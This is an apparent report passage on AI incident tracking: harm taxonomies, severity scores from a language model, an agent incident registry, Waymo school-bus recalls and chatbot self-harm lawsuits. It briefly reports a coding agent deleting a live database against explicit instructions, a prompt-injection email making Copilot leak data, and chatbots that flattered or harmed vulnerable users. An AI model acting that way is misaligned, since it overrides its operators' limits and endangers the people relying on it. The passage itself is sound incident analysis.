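The second taxonomy, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, covers harms. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out the framework behind it. The framework separates tangible harm, which an observer can verify, from intangible harm, which usually can't be observed directly. A broken arm is tangible, while a child's distress at a violent video is intangible, even if the child is visibly crying. The framework also distinguishes a harm event, in which harm definitely occurred, from a harm issue, in which it could have occurred. Near misses are harm issues in which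 the danger was imminent.

CSET counts a harm as an AI harm only if it would not have occurred without the AI system's behaviour. Incident 72 meets this test on the published facts, because police mistook a greeting for a threat after reading the mistranslation. It is therefore a harm event. The damage to the man's civil rights is mostly intangible, although any lost wages would be tangible.

By 2024, when the database had more than 750 incidents, annotators had applied the CSET taxonomy to 214 of them and GMF to 188. Paeth and colleagues found that clearer definitions and examples reduced disagreement between CSET's annotators but did not eliminate it. Labelling by hand is slow, which helps explain why later projects used language models.

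### Scoring severity

CSET's 2023 framework left severity ratings for a later version, but an earlier edition had five levels. The AI Incident Database has published the definitions of these levels. Each definition covers several kinds of harm, so the table below lists the criteria for physical injury and civil liberties separately. Every level above negligible also includes events that nearly had these effects.

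| Level | Physical injury | Civil liberties |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | "minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied" | The same |
| Minor | No separate criterion | "limited damage" |
| Moderate | People "injured (but not killed)" | "materially affected" |
| Severe | A "small number" of people gravely injured or killed | "significantly disrupted", at least regionally or nationally |

A fifth level, critical, covers events that kill many people. By these criteria, the arrest in Incident 72 is probably moderate because it materially affected one man's liberty, though someone who thought the damage was limited could reasonably rate it minor. It isn't severe, because it didn't disrupt civil liberties across a region. Even wrongly imprisoning him for twenty years wouldn't have counted as severe, yet a single death does. The injury criteria depend mainly on how badly people are hurt, while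 the highest civil liberties levels depend on how widely the damage spreads.

The best-known severity scores now come from the AI Incident Tracker, a project of the MIT AI Risk Initiative. It scores incidents from the AI Incident Database from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). According to the initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the scale builds on CSET's work and adds quantifiable criteria. Four of the ten harm categories cover physical harm to people and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other six are financial loss, invasion of privacy, malicious or toxic content, unequal treatment of different groups, violations of civil or human rights, and damage to democratic norms.

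A language model assigns the severity scores. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original process, which sent two requests to a Claude model for each incident. The first produced a summary, a structured list of harms and a classification of the risk. The second scored the harms using only that list, because commentary in the news reports had contributed to misclassifications. The tool also stored a short justification for every decision so people could trace mistakes.

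Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) print some of the results in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*. The tracker gives Incident 2, the bear-repellent accident at Amazon's warehouse, a score of 2 for direct physical harm. This seems low for an accident that put 24 workers in hospital, one in critical condition. Under CSET's older wording, the harm would be at least moderate, the third of five levels, and arguably severe.

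People have checked the tracker's scores only lightly. Mylius reports spot checks, without giving a sample size, in which roughly 20% of incidents may have had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Disagreement was more common in categories that depend on how a report is worded, and a few scores were much further off. In November 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative still relied on spot checks for its *AI Incident Tracker*, had not completed a validation study, and advised users to treat trends as indicative.

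Language models have done better at sorting incidents by type. Allmendinger and colleagues compared a newer Claude model with a human coder on 100 incidents and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, close to perfect agreement. Their labels covered the type of risk, who suffered and which organisation was involved, but not severity. Their result therefore supports using the tracker to find incidents by type more than it supports using its severity scores.

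### Why the scores don't add up

The simplest reason not to rank incidents by the sum of their ten scores is that the categories have no common unit. In the tracker, Incident 1, which exposed children to harmful content, scored 3 for malicious content, while the warehouse accident, which sent 24 people to hospital, scored 2 for physical harm. These scores do not show that Incident 1 was worse. Mylius intends them only as a relative measure within each category.

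The numbers are also ordinal, so they rank levels of harm without measuring the distance between them. Moving from 1 to 2 may add less harm than moving from 4 to 5, but addition treats these steps as equal. It also gives too much weight to the bottom of the scale. An event with negligible harm in every category would total 10, while a deadly accident scoring 4 for physical harm and 1 for everything else would total only 13.

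Double counting is a further risk. The tracker scores each category three times, for direct, indirect and inferred harm, so an incident has 30 scores. If a man loses his job because he was arrested, someone has to decide whether the lost wages are a second harm or part of the first. Yet refusing to combine scores has a drawback too. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found that diffuse harms could get middling scores in several categories at once and never reach a high level in any.

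Giudici and colleagues try to rank the categories without relying on the distances between scores. They used the tracker's data from 10 June 2026, covering 1,498 incidents. Their first measure uses only the order of the ratings and shows how far a category's ratings tend towards the top of the scale. For direct harm, malicious content scored highest, at 0.36, and environmental damage lowest, at 0.25.

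Their second measure counts the incidents at each level and calculates how unevenly they are spread, combining direct, indirect and inferred harm. This almost reverses the ranking, with environmental damage first and malicious content last, because nearly every incident did negligible environmental damage. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* lists only one incident with a direct environmental score above 1. In Giudici and colleagues' formula, a category in which every incident had the same rating would score about 0.462, and environmental damage scored 0.461.

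They warn that a high value doesn't mean greater severity, but suggest it can help identify categories that need attention. That seems doubtful, since a category can rank first because almost nothing happened in it. A safer approach is to keep the ten scores separate, look at the highest, and then read the reports.

### Automatic clusters and agent failures

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor covers far more events than the AI Incident Database because no editor has to read each one. Language models sort its groups of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories, and the monitor gives a reason for each label. One entry, the OECD's *Pregnant Woman Wrongfully Arrested After Faulty Facial Recognition Match in Detroit* (2023), concerns Porcha Woodruff, whom police arrested when she was eight months pregnant. The monitor labels the case an incident on the grounds that the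 use of an AI system led directly to harm to her health and rights, and it cites several other wrongful arrests from the same technology as support. Those arrests are evidence of a recurring failure, but a single failure would get the same label.

*The Agent Incident Registry* is smaller and records more about how systems failed. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record needs a working source and a quotation that establishes what happened. The team set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve the evidence.

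For each event, the registry records how much autonomy the agent had, which tools it could use, what triggered the failure and what safeguards were in place. It also separates actual harm from demonstrations that harm is possible. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry classifies the Replit deletion as realised harm and the Copilot leak as a demonstration, because nobody had documented harm to a Copilot customer.

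| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in ordinary use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Researcher or company disclosed a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The registry can't provide failure rates, and this table shows one reason. Of its records, 38% involve realised harm, but that share would fall if researchers published a hundred more weaknesses, even if agents had become no safer. The registry also doesn't count agents that worked without trouble. Among cases in which a generative system itself acted, harm occurred in 54% of those with fully autonomous agents and 8% of those with simple assistants. The autonomous group also contains many more failures from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show that autonomy caused the difference.

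The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker plants instructions for an agent. None of these tests resembles the 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as the Replit deletion.

The latest available counts for the four collections are not measures of the same thing:

| Collection | What it counts | Who classifies the records | Count |
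|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, each with one or more reports | Human editors | 1,460 (about May 2026) |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Incidents from the AI Incident Database | A language model | 1,600 (November 2026) |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards from clustered news | Language models | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (about May 2026) |
| Agent Incident Registry | Agent-related events, campaigns and weaknesses | A curator and a second reviewer | 487 (September 2026) |

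### 9,001 incidents and what companies disclosed

Company disclosures might fill any gaps in press reports. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this in their study of 9,001 incidents. They merged the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor with AIAAIC, another hand-curated collection, and then looked for companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These companies must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important.

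For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the company's filings from before and after. They checked only whether the filings mentioned that type of risk, not whether the company had foreseen the particular incident.

| Did the company disclose the type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

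In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about risks of that type. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, a type of harm that Alphabet mentioned neither before nor afterwards. Across the sample, companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to public information, democracy or the distribution of power.

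The 50% figure depends on the researchers' division of risks into 24 types. With seven broad types, the undisclosed share falls to 42%, and it falls to 26% if a mention of any AI harm counts as disclosure. Even so, filings are a poor substitute for incident reports, because companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Filings are weakest on widespread social harms, which news databases also tend to miss, so combining the two sources does little to fill that gap.

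### From separate records to a recurring failure

Similar stories found in a database search may not share a cause. The failure-mode test helps by grouping failures that the same remedy would catch. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* includes a version for failures that arrive one at a time. The developer adds a remedy after each failure, and a later failure counts as new only if the existing remedies would not have dealt with it. The paper also allows grouping by a fixed list of failure types or by a measure of similarity between failures. It is meant to help developers decide when to stop testing, but incident editors could use the same rule.

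Whether the arrests in the West Bank and Detroit count as one failure mode or two depends on the remedy. Better Arabic training data would have helped the man in the West Bank but not Woodruff, so an engineer would see two. A police rule against arresting anyone on a machine's output without independent evidence might have prevented both arrests, so a police chief could reasonably see one. Both answers are useful because the engineer and the police chief control different remedies. An editor should therefore record the remedy along with the group.

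Such grouping requires judgement about causes, on which coders often disagree. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents in which AI systems harmed children or put them at risk. Agreement between its coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect), was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. Many researchers regard 0.8 as the level needed for firm conclusions. News stories usually describe who was hurt more clearly than what went wrong.

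Another way to find a pattern is to check whether one group of people appears too often among the reports. Dai and colleagues (2025) proposed a sequential statistical test for finding groups that suffer disproportionate harm. A sequential test lets the analyst check the results after every new report. With an ordinary test, each additional check makes a false alarm more likely, because it is another chance for random variation to look like a real difference.

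Analysts often build sequential tests as betting games. Suppose people over 65 make up 10% of a loan service's applicants, and an analyst wants to know whether its AI system harms them more often than others. The analyst starts with one imaginary dollar and bets that the next report of harm will come from someone over 65. If it does, the stake is multiplied by 2.8, and otherwise by 0.8. If 10% of reports come from this group, the bet is fair, because the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.

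The analyst raises an alarm if the stake ever reaches 20 dollars. In a fair game the chance of this is at most one in 20, however long the game lasts. Suppose that six of the first 20 reports come from people over 65, when two would be expected. The stake is then 2.8⁶ × 0.8¹⁴, or about 21 dollars, which is enough for an alarm even if none of the six reports is serious or convincing on its own.

The alarm shows that a group is over-represented among the reports, but the group may not be harmed more often. The test could give an alarm without any difference in harm if older applicants complain more readily, or miss a real difference if they rarely complain. The method therefore suits a system that collects reports directly from users and records who they are. It would work much worse on the AI Incident Database, where journalists choose most of the cases.

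### How serious are the weaknesses?

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a news database as a series of filters. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and record and report it. The report then has to be found and accepted into the database. Dramatic events with articulate, English-speaking victims are the most likely to get through. In September 2026, for example, the database listed the case of Rebecca Green, an Australian patient who spoke to a national broadcaster after her doctor's AI note-taker falsely recorded that she took psychedelic mushrooms. A patient who never reads the notes won't appear in any database, nor will most people who are overcharged by a biased credit model because of their postcode.

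Mengesha and colleagues reply that a record of known cases still gives a minimum for the total harm. They also argue that a constant bias matters less for trends, since it affects both years of a comparison. The minimum is sound if somebody has checked the entries. The argument about trends depends on the bias staying the same, but press interest in AI and the habits of a small group of contributors change from year to year. Measuring a trend also requires knowing how often people used the systems, which regulators can find out for robotaxis but hardly anyone knows for chatbots.

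Duplicate entries make an incident count less reliable as a minimum. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases from 2025 in which chatbots were linked to self-harm and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. They argue that so much harm goes unreported that even an inflated count is probably below the true total. That may be right, but someone trying to identify a recurring failure could easily mistake many articles about one death for a series of deaths. For that purpose, the AI Incident Database's slower, human editing is worth the loss of coverage.

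The lack of technical detail is harder to fix. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared 6,297 software security records with 342 records of AI harm from AIAAIC. The paper treats its counts of harms as the weaker measurements because the harm records read like journalism, while the security records read like engineering documents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) similarly objects that public databases rarely contain an agent's logs or written reasoning, which investigators may need to find out why it acted as it did.

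Paeth and colleagues answer that some facts would be missing even if the law required companies to report every incident. They prefer to record the uncertainty openly, as GMF does, and note that uncertainty hasn't stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity. This is a good reason to keep the databases. But aviation has long had mandatory reports with analytical findings, while the annotators of Incident 72 worked from newspaper articles and their knowledge of similar systems. They could identify limited training data as a plausible cause, but only Facebook could have searched its records to see how many other greetings it had mistranslated as threats. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep such records and give them to investigators on request.

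## Robotaxi crashes: reports, rates and recalls

In the United States, companies that run self-driving cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and must recall vehicles that have a safety defect. An entry in the AI Incident Database, by contrast, doesn't oblige anyone to act. Self-driving cars probably have the most complete system of any AI product for recording single failures, identifying recurring ones and requiring a remedy.

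### What companies must report

NHTSA has required crash reports under a standing order since 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and covers two kinds of system. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving, at least under certain conditions. Level 2 driver assistance systems steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road. The order applies to a crash if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended.

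| What happened | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an air bag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
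| Less damage, but the car crashed alone or hit something | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| No physical impact | No report | No report |

The five days begin when a company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't checked the facts. Late or untruthful reports can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may ask it to withhold the written description of the crash.

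NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year of crashes involving automated driving and 3,700 of crashes involving Level 2 systems, according to its May notice *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). The agency decided to keep its crash-reporting order unchanged and plans to make it a permanent regulation. It rejected proposals to add near misses because reporting them would increase the burden on companies.

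Staff at NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation use the reports, along with complaints and news stories, to decide what to investigate. They usually start with a preliminary evaluation, in which they can compel a company to hand over records, video and internal analyses. A company that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and recall the vehicles, though a recall for a software fault can consist of just an update. If the agency later doubts that the remedy worked, it can open a recall query.

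Engineers can recall a whole fleet after one event, because every car with the same software has the same fault. Waymo's recall reports list the defect as present in 100% of the affected vehicles. In such a recall, engineers treat the event as the first known case of a recurring failure.

### How Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for one in Atlanta, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side while children were getting off. A local television station broadcast video of the incident, and NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October.

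NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the evaluation, lists one media report and no reports from the manufacturer. The car didn't hit anything, so the standing order didn't require Waymo to report the incident. NHTSA still considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

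The school district in Austin, Texas, found the evidence. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school* reports that the Atlanta case prompted the district to review footage from its own buses. The district, which was neither a customer of the company nor a regulator, carried out this look-back review using cameras it had installed to catch human drivers.

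It had no access to Waymo's logs, but by late November it had documented 19 cases. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

Waymo had also noticed a problem, and its engineers found a cause while analysing a rise in such events in October. The company describes it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release dated 20 August had changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo designs its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles, and after the release a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive on.

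Waymo installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The Austin district asked the company to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo refused. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, head of the Office of Defects Investigation, asked in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), whether Waymo planned to file a recall. The company filed one on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles.

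The recall put Waymo's explanation and the date of its fix on the public record, where NHTSA could check them against later events. It did not change how the cars drove, because every car already had the new software by then.

Waymo's explanation doesn't cover every case. The company dates the behaviour to the August release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reports that the city's schools had recorded cases since May. Waymo had defined the failure by its mechanism, whereas NHTSA defined it by what the cars did. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) demanded details of every case where a car passed a bus that was loading or unloading, whatever the cause. This wider definition was safer because it could also reveal faults that Waymo hadn't found.

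### Did the failure continue?

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the update. By late January 2026, Austin had recorded at least four more violations, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't enforce them, opened its own investigation.

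One of the later cases had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January and prompted a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

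The November update stopped cars from moving off to get out of a bus's way, but it wouldn't have prevented the human assistant's wrong answer in January. The January case is therefore a second failure mode under the failure-mode test. A stricter rule that cars never pass an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answers, might have prevented both failures, provided the car recognised the arm. The school district had less reason to care about the distinction, because the danger to children was the same.

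On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its evaluation with a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, but that the agency hasn't published the total. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to record and report the pass, and schools close for the summer.

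### Other robotaxi cases in 2026

Waymo recalled its fleet much faster after a car drove into floodwater. On 20 April, an empty car detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. Waymo restricted where its cars could drive that same day and decided on a recall four days later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This one event led Waymo to recall 3,791 vehicles. The company was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.

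Waymo took longer to resolve failures at freeway roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past signs into closed sections. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The company restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated them all by 29 June.

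The seven cars in May are also an example of common-cause failure, because they shared the software that caused the mistake. This didn't complicate the remedy, since one company owned the cars and could restrict them all at once. But the remedy may not have lasted. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars entered sections closed for roadworks, according to the Albanian news site Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026).

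Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, also recalled its whole fleet after one event. On 20 June, one of its cars drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke (Barmann, 2026, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*).

NHTSA has other inquiries open that haven't led to a recall:

- In January, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA is examining whether the car should have been more cautious so close to a school.
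- On 3 September, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The agency opened an audit the same day, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), to check how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards.
- In October, the agency began reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones, according to AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones*.

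NHTSA began the Cybercab audit without waiting for a failure, whereas the other cases began only after someone saw a car do something wrong.

### Why a count needs a denominator

Most of Waymo's school-bus incidents came after the update, but that doesn't prove the update failed. The period after the update was much longer, and the cars may have met many more buses in that time.

| | Before the update | After the update |
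|---|---|---|
| Weeks of school | 10 | 40 |
| Stopped buses met per week | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Total stopped buses met | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| Illegal passes | 20 | 30 |
| Rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

In this example, 60% of the passes happened after the update, yet the rate fell by three-quarters. If the cars had met only 20,000 buses after the update, the same 30 passes would have raised the rate by half. Even a large fall wouldn't prove that the remedy was adequate, since cars would still have driven past children getting on or off a bus 30 times.

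*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) explains that a rate of harm is the number of observed harms (the numerator) divided by the number of opportunities for harm, or exposure (the denominator). Without a denominator, it is unclear whether a rise in reported harms comes from more reporting, wider use or greater risk.

Santoro considers self-driving cars the one area of AI where this problem largely doesn't exist, because companies and regulators can measure how far the cars drive. They can, but federal data only partly covers that mileage. In May 2026, NHTSA refused to add fleet mileage to its standing order, which it describes as "an early-warning mechanism" and not a tool for comparing companies. NHTSA can demand mileage during an investigation, but anyone who wants a crash rate before then has to find the mileage elsewhere, such as in the annual reports California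 requires from companies testing self-driving cars.

Tesla's first Cybercab figures show how little can be learned from federal crash reports without mileage. NHTSA's data showed eight crashes in the car's first two months of public service, according to the Vietnamese outlet Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026). Four involved driverless taxis at less than 5 mph. The other four involved test cars with steering wheels and human supervisors, one of which was travelling at 53 mph. Adding them together mixes two kinds of driving, and neither group's crash rate can be calculated without the distance its cars had covered. Tesla also withheld the descriptions of the four supervised crashes.

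Miles are the wrong denominator for some road hazards. If Waymo sent more cars onto freeways, where school buses don't stop, its illegal passes per mile would fall even if its cars drove no better near buses. NHTSA asked Waymo for a better measure, the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo's comparison with human drivers has a similar weakness. The company has mentioned that people in Austin committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year, but they surely met far more buses than its cars did.

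Robotaxi crashes can be counted per mile driven, but most other uses of AI have no comparable measure. Nearly all of the 500 largest US companies use software to manage job applications, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences. In health care, Santoro identifies several possible denominators: every model output, every decision in which a clinician responds to one, or every patient encounter in which AI plays any part. If one patient is harmed during a hospital stay with 300 model outputs and six AI-assisted decisions, the rate is one in 300, one in six or one in one, depending on the denominator. None of these rates shows that AI caused the harm, which would require a comparison with patients treated without it.

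### Six phases borrowed from public health

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments didn't know the true number of infections, so they judged which phase an outbreak had reached and chose their measures accordingly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing the same for types of AI incident.

| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have gone undetected |
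| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic, with a very low rate and no sustained growth |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | The number of incidents grows faster than use of the systems, without effective controls |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate settles at a high level, and controls have not reduced it much |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe |
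| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild, and the controls work |

A type of incident can also return to an earlier phase, for instance if a control stops working. Abraham and colleagues suggest that regulators could simply monitor during the first two phases, but should investigate at once when a harm is expanding rapidly or has become endemic without effective controls. The phases describe how a harm develops over time, which the labels single, recurring and systemic leave out. A recurring failure could be in any phase from the second onwards.

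To test the scheme, the researchers took 75 self-driving incidents, covered by 565 reports, from the AI Incident Database. The incidents occurred between July 2014 and February 2025, and the reports came an average of 170 days after the event. The researchers tried to correct for this delay, miles driven and changes in media attention. They then used statistical models to look for hidden changes in risk, and applied a simple rule that assigned each month to a phase based on how high the risk was and whether it was rising.

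### Why the models weren't enough

To check the results, Abraham and colleagues compared the database with California's collision records for January 2019 to February 2025. Companies that test self-driving cars in the state must report every collision within ten days, whether or not the press covers it.

The two barely matched. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship. Shifting one series by two months to allow for late reporting raised it only to 0.199, which wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers assigned phases to both series, they agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was therefore close to zero:

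(15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) ≈ 0.062

The models also missed turning points. An algorithm found five abrupt changes in California's records and three in the database, and only two of the dates matched.

The mismatch arises partly because California's records include minor collisions, while the database mostly contains events that made the news, no more than four a month. With so few incidents, one extra story can look like a change of phase. The database had no incidents in 57% of the months studied, and the rule labelled all of these months "no evidenced occurrence", even those that followed well-publicised deaths. It never used either of the "rare" phases, though "rare" seems the obvious description of a harm that reached the database 75 times in more than ten years.

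Adjusting for mileage helped less than Abraham and colleagues imply. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the raw number of incidents stayed roughly level while the number per million miles appeared to fall. They conclude that growing use, not growing risk, explains the incident counts. But the data are only compatible with falling risk and do not establish it, because the decline had a p-value of 0.274 and random variation could easily have produced it.

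Abraham and colleagues concluded that statistical models alone couldn't determine the phase, and proposed panels of experts who would combine the incident data with their knowledge of the industry. They didn't convene a panel, but showed how an expert might reason from the database alone. They excluded Tesla's human-supervised cars, focused on California, and chose three events: Waymo's first recorded incident there in 2016, the first incident involving its rival Cruise in 2022, and the 2023 accident after which Cruise withdrew. These roughly mark when the number of robotaxis on California's roads changed.

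This is a sensible way to read sparse data, but it is weak evidence that experts would do better than the models. The researchers already knew the industry's history, and they identified changes in deployment, not in how dangerous each car was. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, but Waymo's August 2025 release made its cars less safe around school buses. An expert who relied on that assumption might have dismissed the first reports as a result of more cars on the road. A fair test would be to give several independent experts the database without California's records, then compare their answers with those records.

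### Deepfakes, where nobody can count the miles

The second case study covers deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. Criminals use them for fraud, among other things. Abraham and colleagues found 296 incidents in the database from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody records how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers guessed at exposure from the popularity of the software. They counted the stars on eight deepfake projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and halved the weight of each star every 24 months.

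After adjusting for this measure and for Google searches about deepfakes, they found that the risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents surged, and stayed high for 43 months. Their six-phase rule classified deepfakes as "endemic and mitigated", but they overrode it and described deepfakes as endemic and unmitigated because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the problem at its source.

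The rise in March 2022 remained after several changes to the calculation, including shorter half-lives for the stars, but every version used GitHub stars. A star shows that somebody liked or bookmarked a project, not that anyone used it, and one person can create thousands of fake stars. People who use a commercial app or website may never visit GitHub. If these services grew faster than the number of stars, wider use would look like greater risk. The result is much less certain than a crash rate based on miles.

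There is also no one who could recall deepfake software, because anonymous users around the world already have copies. Uber, by contrast, could suspend all its self-driving operations after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Controlling the platforms where people share deepfakes may work better. Abraham and colleagues found that the adjusted risk fell after TikTok introduced a policy on deepfakes in August 2020, while later international declarations and laws had no such effect. But the lasting rise of 2022 came afterwards, so even if the policy caused the fall, one platform's rules did not keep the problem down for long.

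## Chatbots and self-harm: a recurring harm without a reliable rate

Regulators can compare robotaxi crashes with miles driven, but nobody has published a count of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged someone to self-harm. Public evidence comes mainly from lawsuits, which describe a few conversations in detail, and from providers' estimates of how many users seem to be in distress.

### From single deaths to a recurring failure

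One of the first cases to reach a court concerned a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after becoming absorbed in a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with fictional characters. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let the claims about the chatbot's design go ahead. The parties settled before the court decided them, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

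In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. They also allege in their complaint that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence (Orlins, *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and blames Raine's "misuse" of the chatbot (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The company says that he had had suicidal thoughts since the age of 11 and that ChatGPT pointed him to crisis resources more than 100 times.

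Later lawsuits suggest that Raine's death was part of a recurring failure. In November 2025, seven more suits followed in California, four over suicides and three over delusions that had led to psychiatric hospital care. Lawyers then asked for one judge to handle all eight cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths among them, of people aged 16 to 48. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate twelve cases. They share an argument about "sycophantic design", which National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains as the claim that a system built to please will tell vulnerable people what they want to hear.

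Families and their lawyers therefore revealed the pattern, and a court coordinated their lawsuits under one name and case number. Courts coordinate similar lawsuits to manage them together, and this court has not found that the deaths share a cause.

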